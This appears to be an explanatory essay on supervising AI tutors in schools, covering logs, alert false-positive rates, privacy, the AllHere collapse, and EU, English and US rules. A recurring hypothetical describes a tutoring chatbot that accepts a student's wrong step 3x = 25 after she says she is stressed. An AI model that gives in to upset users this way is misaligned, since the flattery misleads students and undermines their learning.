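A log lets a teacher find out later what a chatbot told a student. If a parent complains that the chatbot gave her daughter the answers, the school can read the conversation. A teacher who reads several logs may also notice a pattern, such as a chatbot that explains equations well but gives the answer whenever a student says she is upset.

In the 2025 trial, Eedi's platform logged each draft, the tutor's decision and the message the student received, so the researchers could work out what supervision had changed. A school should ask for the same records, along with the date and anything needed to repeat the conversation, such as the model version and system prompt.

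Few teachers could read every exchange their students have with an AI tutor. Five classes a day with 600 exchanges each would produce 3,000, which would take more than eight hours to read at ten seconds each. Reading ten randomly chosen conversations a week is more manageable and would catch common faults. If an AI tutor gives away answers in a fifth of its conversations, a sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Finding no problems in a sample of that size is almost no evidence that rare dangers are absent, so schools use alerts for those.

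### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose students send 100,000 messages, of which 100 show a real safety concern. The software flags 90 per cent of the real concerns and 1 per cent of the harmless messages.

True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Staff receive 1,089 alerts, of which about one in twelve is real, and the software misses messages from ten students that it should have flagged. At five minutes per alert, checking them takes about 91 hours. Most alerts are false because harmless messages are so much more common, as with the automated judges used in testing.

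The supplier can require stronger evidence before the software sends an alert. The second row below shows a possible result, using invented rates of 70 and 0.1 per cent.

| Setting | Real concerns flagged | Real concerns missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Less sensitive | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The less sensitive setting saves a lot of staff time but misses three times as many real concerns. A school with several counsellors might reasonably prefer the more sensitive setting, while a school with only one might respond better to alerts from the less sensitive one. Someone also has to check the alerts at night and at weekends, or a correct warning may go unread until Monday.

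Gaggle, a company that monitors students' school accounts, sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework, according to Fortune (2025). That is a much lower share of false alerts than in the worked example, but it does not show how many real concerns the software missed. Companies rarely publish their false-alert rates, so schools usually have to work them out themselves.

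The monitoring company Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 American school districts from December 2025 to February 2026. It flagged about one in 50 as a possible sign of violence, bullying or self-harm, Education Week reported, or roughly 24,000 flags in total and 18 per district. Because a flag marks only a possible concern, the number of flags does not measure how many students were in danger.

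False alerts can also hurt students. The news investigation *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes a student in Vancouver, Washington, who was called to the principal's office because of a short story she had written. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that alert software may misjudge the risk for some groups of students, and that alerts may bring students of colour into contact with the police. A school can reduce these harms by having a trained staff member read the surrounding conversation before anyone confronts the student or calls the police, unless the danger seems immediate.

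### The cost to privacy

Every form of supervision lets more people see what students write. Gaggle's alerts contain links to screenshots of students' work. For the first 72 hours, anyone with the link can open the screenshots without logging in. The company says emergency contacts need to respond quickly from their phones, often at night. This is a real need, but a forwarded link could show a student's private writing to people who have no reason to see it.

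Giving the software less information protects students' privacy but can make its help worse. Tutor CoPilot replaced the names of students and tutors with placeholders and sent GPT-4 no more than the ten most recent messages. In early tests, tutors preferred suggestions based on more of the conversation. Replacing names does not remove other personal details, such as an email address or a story about a student's family.

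A school can limit each staff member's access to students' conversations according to what that person needs. A mathematics teacher needs to know that a student keeps adding when she should subtract, but usually not that she wrote about her parents' divorce. The school's safeguarding lead may need to read that message if it suggests danger. Students should also know who can read their conversations and for how long. Some will then write less about their problems, and some may stop admitting when they do not understand algebra.

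## Who is responsible, and how the law classifies these systems

Suppose the company behind a school's tutoring chatbot switches to a newer model over a weekend. On Monday a student rewrites 3x + 5 = 20 as 3x = 25, and the chatbot corrects her. She replies that she is stressed and that her step must be close enough, and the chatbot agrees. On Friday she makes the same mistake in a written test.

Three organisations influenced that reply: the developer of the model, the supplier that built the tutor, and the school that gave it to her.

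| | What it can see | What it can change | What it can reasonably promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training methods and test results, and some messages if its contracts allow | The model, for every product that uses it | Documentation, and notice before it withdraws a version |
| Product supplier | The system prompt, the model version and the logs from all its schools | The prompt, the filters and the choice of model | Test results for particular situations, and repairs within a set time |
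| School | The student, her written work and any logs the supplier shares | Who uses the tutor, when and for what | Supervision, and a person to complain to |

The teacher, the supplier and the developer could all truthfully tell the student's parents that they had kept their promises, yet none of them has all the information needed to notice the failure. The teacher sees a wrong answer on the test but has no reason to suspect the tutor. The supplier has the conversation, among many thousands of others, but not the test score. The developer may know that its new model gives in to upset users slightly more often than the old one, but not that a school relies on it for algebra.

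The supplier is in the best position to prevent this, because it chose the model and could have retested the tutor before switching. But it can't repair the model, and if the developer guarantees nothing about accuracy, a supplier that guarantees accuracy to schools takes on the whole risk. A single publisher usually writes both the rules and the hints for an algebra tutor, so a school with a complaint knows whom to contact.

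### The collapse of AllHere

A supplier's promises are also worth little if the supplier fails. In 2023 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million for Ed, a chatbot for students and their families. The district launched Ed in March 2024. In June AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and its founder left as chief executive. The district, which had paid about $3 million by then, switched the chatbot off. AllHere went bankrupt later that year. In November federal prosecutors charged the founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and customers.

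Those charges concern investors' money, not Ed's replies, so the former executive's allegations about student data, which became public just after the collapse, show more about the chain of responsibility. Checking them would have required tracing which companies received students' messages and what those companies kept. AllHere had designed the system and held the contracts with those companies, but most of the people who could explain it had left. The district could turn Ed off but could not repair it or easily find out what it had done.

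A school can use its contract to prepare for the supplier closing. The contract can require the supplier to list every company that receives student data and to give the school regular copies of the logs. It can also require those companies to delete the data on the school's instruction, even if the supplier no longer exists. The school would still lose the product. It might keep using an old tutoring program on its own computers for years after the publisher closed, but a chatbot works only while somebody pays for the model.

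### How EU law sorts products by purpose

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. In the algebra example, the supplier is the tutor's provider and the school is its deployer. The model's developer has separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build products on its model.

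Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. In education, Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses:

- deciding who gets into a school, course or training programme, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what students have learned;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation, keep the systems accurate and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools that use a high-risk system must keep its logs, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Member states must also ensure the documentation remains available if a provider goes bankrupt, which would help anyone investigating a company like AllHere.

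These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties may start later for some schools. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 if the system was on the market before August 2026 and its design has not changed significantly.

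The Commission opened the draft guidelines to consultation on 19 May 2026, and the final version may classify some systems differently. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But companies and national regulators will still use them to decide which products are high-risk.

For tutors, the most important distinction in the draft is between summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, and formative assessment, which only guides further learning. The European Commission reads "evaluate learning outcomes" as covering only summative assessment, so a program that marks exams, or homework that counts towards the final grade, is high-risk. Intelligent tutoring systems, adaptive practice programs and dashboards that show teachers their students' progress generally are not.

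This reading is sensible, but the Act's wording does not clearly support it. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An algebra tutor does this when it estimates a student's skill and chooses her next problem. If the Court of Justice took the phrase literally, every tutoring system with a learner model could be classified as high-risk.

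The draft also makes the classification depend on how a tutor's reports are used. In one example, a learning assistant gives students feedback and produces a report with grades at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use those reports when they decide students' final grades. The same software would probably not be high-risk if teachers used its reports only to plan the next lesson.

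An AI system that grades exams is still high-risk even if a teacher approves every mark. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and that human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it cannot also exempt a system from those requirements. This seems right, because a supervisor can easily stop checking carefully.

A provider can claim an exemption if its system only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. A program that averages a student's grades qualifies. The exemption does not apply to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as a student's abilities or behaviour.

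Two of the draft's conclusions about cheating are harder to defend. It exempts software that analyses a student's typing and mouse movements to confirm a human proctor's suspicion, on the grounds that this improves the proctor's finished work. But analysing a student's behaviour for signs of cheating looks like profiling, and a proctor who already suspects the student may too readily accept a report that agrees. The draft also leaves plagiarism checks on homework out of the monitoring category because no one supervises students while they do it. AI-text detectors would presumably be left out for the same reason, although a false accusation over an essay can do as much harm as one over an exam.

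### Assistants sold for everything

A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no single purpose, so its classification depends heavily on how its provider describes it. Under the draft, if a company presents an assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. The whole system then counts as high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Excluding exam marking in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show a teacher marking exams with the product.

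OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 show how hard this test could be to meet. They prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review, so a teacher who checked each mark before entering it would comply. But human review does not affect the classification, so the policy does not exclude the high-risk use.

Companies may well challenge this part of the draft because it partly blurs the Act's distinction between a system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". When a company markets a system broadly, the draft counts foreseeable uses as intended ones. But a company that advertises an assistant for every task should expect teachers to use it for marking.

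If the approach is kept, most companies will probably try to exclude high-risk uses clearly enough that their systems aren't classified as high-risk. That could shift the duties to schools.

### When a school takes on a provider's duties

Article 25 of the Act gives three ways for a school, a supplier or anyone else to acquire a provider's duties.

The first is to put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A university would do this if it licensed an exam grader and offered it to its departments as the university's own, though a contract can divide the work differently. The second is to modify a high-risk system substantially. A school district might do this by retraining a grader on its own students' essays, but probably not by entering a new mark scheme.

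The third is the most likely to surprise a school. It applies to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. If a supplier sells a tutoring chatbot strictly for practice and a school uses its reports to set term grades, the school has changed the chatbot's purpose and may have to meet the provider's duties for it. The same could happen if a school told its teachers to mark exams with a general assistant whose provider had properly excluded that use.

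A school could hardly fulfil those duties, because it would have to document how the system works and show that it is accurate without access to the model or its training data. Normally the original provider must cooperate and share the necessary information. But Article 25 lifts that obligation if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion keeps the provider out of the high-risk category and would also excuse it from helping the school.

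It is less clear whether a single teacher who pastes essays into a general assistant for marking changes the system's purpose or merely misuses it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until it settles this question, a school's safest course is to forbid the use of general assistants for marks that count, and to buy a grading system from a supplier that accepts the provider's duties in writing.

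Responsibility is clearer for companies that build products from general-purpose models. A supplier that turns such a model into an exam grader and sells it under its own name is the grader's provider from the start.

### Emotions in typed text

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. At first sight, this would prevent an AI tutor from noticing a student's distress.

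The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education does not cover software that infers emotions only from what a student writes. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply that definition to the ban. It is therefore illegal for a webcam system to label a student bored from her expression, but not for software to infer despair from the words "wont matter soon anyway". The Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric, so tutoring software may not infer that she is anxious from the rhythm of her typing.

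A spoken tutor could check a transcript for signs that a student is distressed, but it would need the safety exception to judge her mood from her tone of voice. Even under that exception, the system could be high-risk.

One reason for the ban was that software is unreliable at inferring emotions from faces and voices, partly because people and cultures express them differently. Written statements are better evidence, though they can still mislead, for example when a student writes a joke or short story. The distinction may still seem odd to a student, since her words usually reveal more about her than her face does. Data protection law still applies to whatever the software concludes.

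### England's product standards

The AI Act classifies products by their intended purpose, whereas England's standards of January 2026 mostly describe how generative AI products for schools should behave. The education secretary, quoted by Chantler-Hicks in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, said the update was meant "to get ahead of emerging harms". Some of its requirements therefore go beyond the current evidence.

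The Department for Education expects an AI tutor to begin with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It also expects that switching from a coaching mode to one that gives answers more freely should take some effort or a teacher's approval. ChatGPT's study mode would not meet this expectation because students can easily leave it. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, so a student revising something she has already mastered could get a direct answer.

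To discourage attachment, a product should not use phrases such as "You can trust me", ask about personal matters, or keep asking questions when a student tries to leave. It should remind students that AI cannot replace human relationships. The standards also list sycophancy and flattery as forms of manipulation. Although their example is excessive praise for an idea, a tutor that accepted a mistake such as 3x = 25 would arguably break both this rule and the one against misleading users.

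Suppliers should publish a protocol for mental health crises. They should also obtain and confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before anyone can use the product. This simple requirement could prevent an alert about a suicidal student from going to someone who has left the school.

The monitoring requirements are more ambitious. Products should report to teachers how long each student uses them, how often students ask the system to do their thinking, and how often it complies. They should also report how much personal or emotional information a student shares, without revealing what she wrote. Suggested signs that a student is offloading her thinking include clicking to reveal a solution and pasting text into an answer box. These signs are easy to count but can easily be misread. A student who pastes in a paragraph she wrote in a word processor would show the second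 sign, while one who retypes an answer from her phone would show neither.

The standards are guidance, so a supplier does not break the law merely by ignoring them. In an April 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, a junior education minister said that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*). Some of the laws behind the standards, including those on data protection and equality, do bind suppliers and schools. The Online Safety Act covers AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May that the government had also taken powers over unregulated chatbots through the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

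The government has since moved towards firmer rules. On 3 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said it was working on a code of practice for education technology (Tes, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*, 2026). A week later the department began consulting on a certification scheme. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the department would run the scheme and certify products that meet its safety requirements. Participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies took part. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, but also extend beyond generative AI to filtering tools and the management information systems in which schools keep their records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

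On 17 November, Waugh went much further, saying in answer to a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Taken literally, this conflicts with his department's standards, which list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the products they cover. It also fits badly with the department's plan, published a week earlier, to certify AI tutoring tools. Waugh may have meant only unrestricted chatbots such as ChatGPT. A minister's remark does not change the standards or the law, but a head teacher about to sign a contract for a chatbot might reasonably wait for an explanation.

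### American privacy law

The United States has no federal law that classifies educational AI by risk. Its two main laws on children's and students' data are much older than chatbots.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records and limits the school's freedom to share them. A school can give records to a software company without asking parents if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do, the company uses the records only for that work, and the school directly controls how the company uses them. With a chatbot, this control has to extend to the model's developer and anyone else who receives the messages. The ultimate penalty is the loss of federal funding, which the government has never imposed, and parents cannot sue under FERPA.

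The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies directly to companies, but protects only children under 13. A company must get a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal information, though schools can often consent on parents' behalf for educational products. When the Federal Trade Commission amended its rules under the act in 2025, it explained that training AI on children's information is not integral to a service, so a company needs separate consent to share the information for that purpose.

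COPPA and FERPA give almost no protection to a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for help on her own account. She is too old for COPPA, and FERPA does not apply because her school did not share any records. Neither law covers false explanations, unfair marks or answers given too freely. Civil rights law bars schools that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, sex or disability, including through software, but a family would first have to discover that the software had treated their child differently.

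### State rules in 2026

States have begun to fill some of these gaps. Ohio required its school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026 but left much of the content to them. A California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, defines them partly by what they can do. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with some exceptions, such as customer service bots. An AI tutor that remembers a student's troubles and asks about them the next day might qualify, even if its supplier doesn't call it a companion.

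Florida regulates mainly by type of technology. The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, an amendment, would require school districts and charter schools to adopt rules on AI teaching tools by 1 July 2027. The amendment date is blank in the text, so districts should confirm that the state has adopted it before relying on the details.

The amendment covers generative AI that a school makes available to students for lessons, tutoring, practice or feedback. Before a student uses such a tool directly, the school would have to let parents choose whether to opt in and offer a comparable alternative without AI for students who are not opted in. The tool would have to keep conversation records for at least 30 days so that parents could read them. Suppliers would have to disclose known limitations, but schools could still approve a tool that nobody had independently evaluated.

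Giving parents access to conversations is a safeguard against bad teaching, because a parent who sees the tool wrongly accept 3x = 25 can complain. But it could also stop a student from confiding in anyone through the tool, especially if her problem is at home. Under England's standards, teachers instead receive a report of a student's level of emotional engagement without seeing what she wrote.

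Florida's amendment would also bar schools from deploying AI designed, marketed or configured to meet students' social or emotional needs, or to simulate friendship. An AI tutor could presumably still direct a distressed student to a counsellor, since that is not companionship. But a supplier that added the distress monitoring England expects would have to disclose it, because the amendment would prohibit undisclosed monitoring of behaviour and psychological profiling.

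The Florida Department of Education exempts AI that does not interact with students, or whose purpose is to analyse, classify, predict or detect. The exemption covers dropout predictors and proctoring software, including the kinds with documented differences in error rates between groups.

### Four products under three sets of rules

The table applies these rules to four typical products. The EU column follows the Commission's draft, and the American column combines federal privacy law with Florida's text.

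| Product | European Union | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra tutor with prewritten hints | Not high-risk if schools use it only for practice | Outside the generative AI standards | FERPA and, for younger children, COPPA; outside Florida's text |
| Exam grader | High-risk, even if a teacher approves each mark | Covered if it uses generative AI, mainly by the general standards | FERPA; outside Florida's text if it does not interact with students |
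| Tutoring chatbot supplied by a school | Not high-risk if purely formative, but must make clear that it is AI | Covered in full | FERPA and, for younger children, COPPA; covered by Florida's text |
| Unrestricted assistant | High-risk unless its provider consistently excludes such uses | Covered if companies market it to schools or schools make it available | On a student's own account, only COPPA, if she is under 13; Florida's text applies if the school supplies it |

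EU law places its heaviest duties on exam-grading systems and few on tutoring chatbots, while England has detailed expectations for chatbots but few that are specific to grading. A grading system should perform consistently, avoid bias and do what its supplier claims, but no standard sets a maximum error rate for marks. A company that sells both products in both places cannot assume that meeting one set of rules will satisfy the other.

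Some systems may fall outside the EU, English and Florida rules. In the EU, a dropout predictor like Wisconsin's would probably count as a dashboard for teachers, as long as schools did not use it to place students. The predictor generates no text, so England's standards would not apply, and Florida's wording excludes prediction. Privacy and discrimination laws would still apply, but nobody would have to test the predictor's error rates before schools used it.

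### The case for regulating by use

A student who fails an examination because of a wrong mark suffers the same harm whether a general-purpose model or an older essay scorer produced the mark. Rules based on how a system is used cover both cases. They also avoid placing the same burden on a program that decides university places and one that corrects French pronunciation, even if both run on the same model. The European Commission makes a similar argument for keeping the high-risk list short.

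The approach also suits auditors, because they can count the errors of a system with one defined use. If the law had listed dropout prediction as a high-risk use, auditors would have found Wisconsin's false alarms years earlier.

### The case against

A provider has to classify a general assistant before putting it on the market, but the assistant's use can change from one message to the next. A student who asks it about equations can ask it about suicide an hour later, whatever purpose the provider has stated.

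Providers also write those statements themselves, and they have a reason to describe their products in the way that attracts the fewest duties. In written evidence to MPs, the EDDS Institute raised a related problem in England, arguing that certification and procurement schemes for education technology rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of what the products do.

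The most serious objection is that a list of important decisions leaves out most of the harm to learning. The plain chat program in the Turkish trial lowered students' exam scores, but it didn't grade students or place them in courses. The Commission's draft treats this kind of practice as formative, so a tutor built only to provide it would not be high-risk, even if it agreed with students' mistakes.

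The EU could add tutoring to Annex III, but that would also burden ordinary practice software, including algebra tutors supported by decades of evidence. England's approach is better suited to conversation, because a rule against giving full answers too early applies whatever the supplier says its product is for. But by writing teaching methods into standards, the government may preserve advice that later research contradicts. For example, under the standards, a product would normally make a student attempt a first step even if a worked example would teach her more.

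Regulators could reasonably regulate software by its use where it helps decide grades, admissions or accusations of cheating, and set behaviour tests for any product that talks with students. AI-text detectors and dropout predictors belong in the first group, although the Commission's draft seems to leave both out. For the second group, England's certification scheme will be much more useful if certifiers try the products themselves, using the same test conversations for each one.
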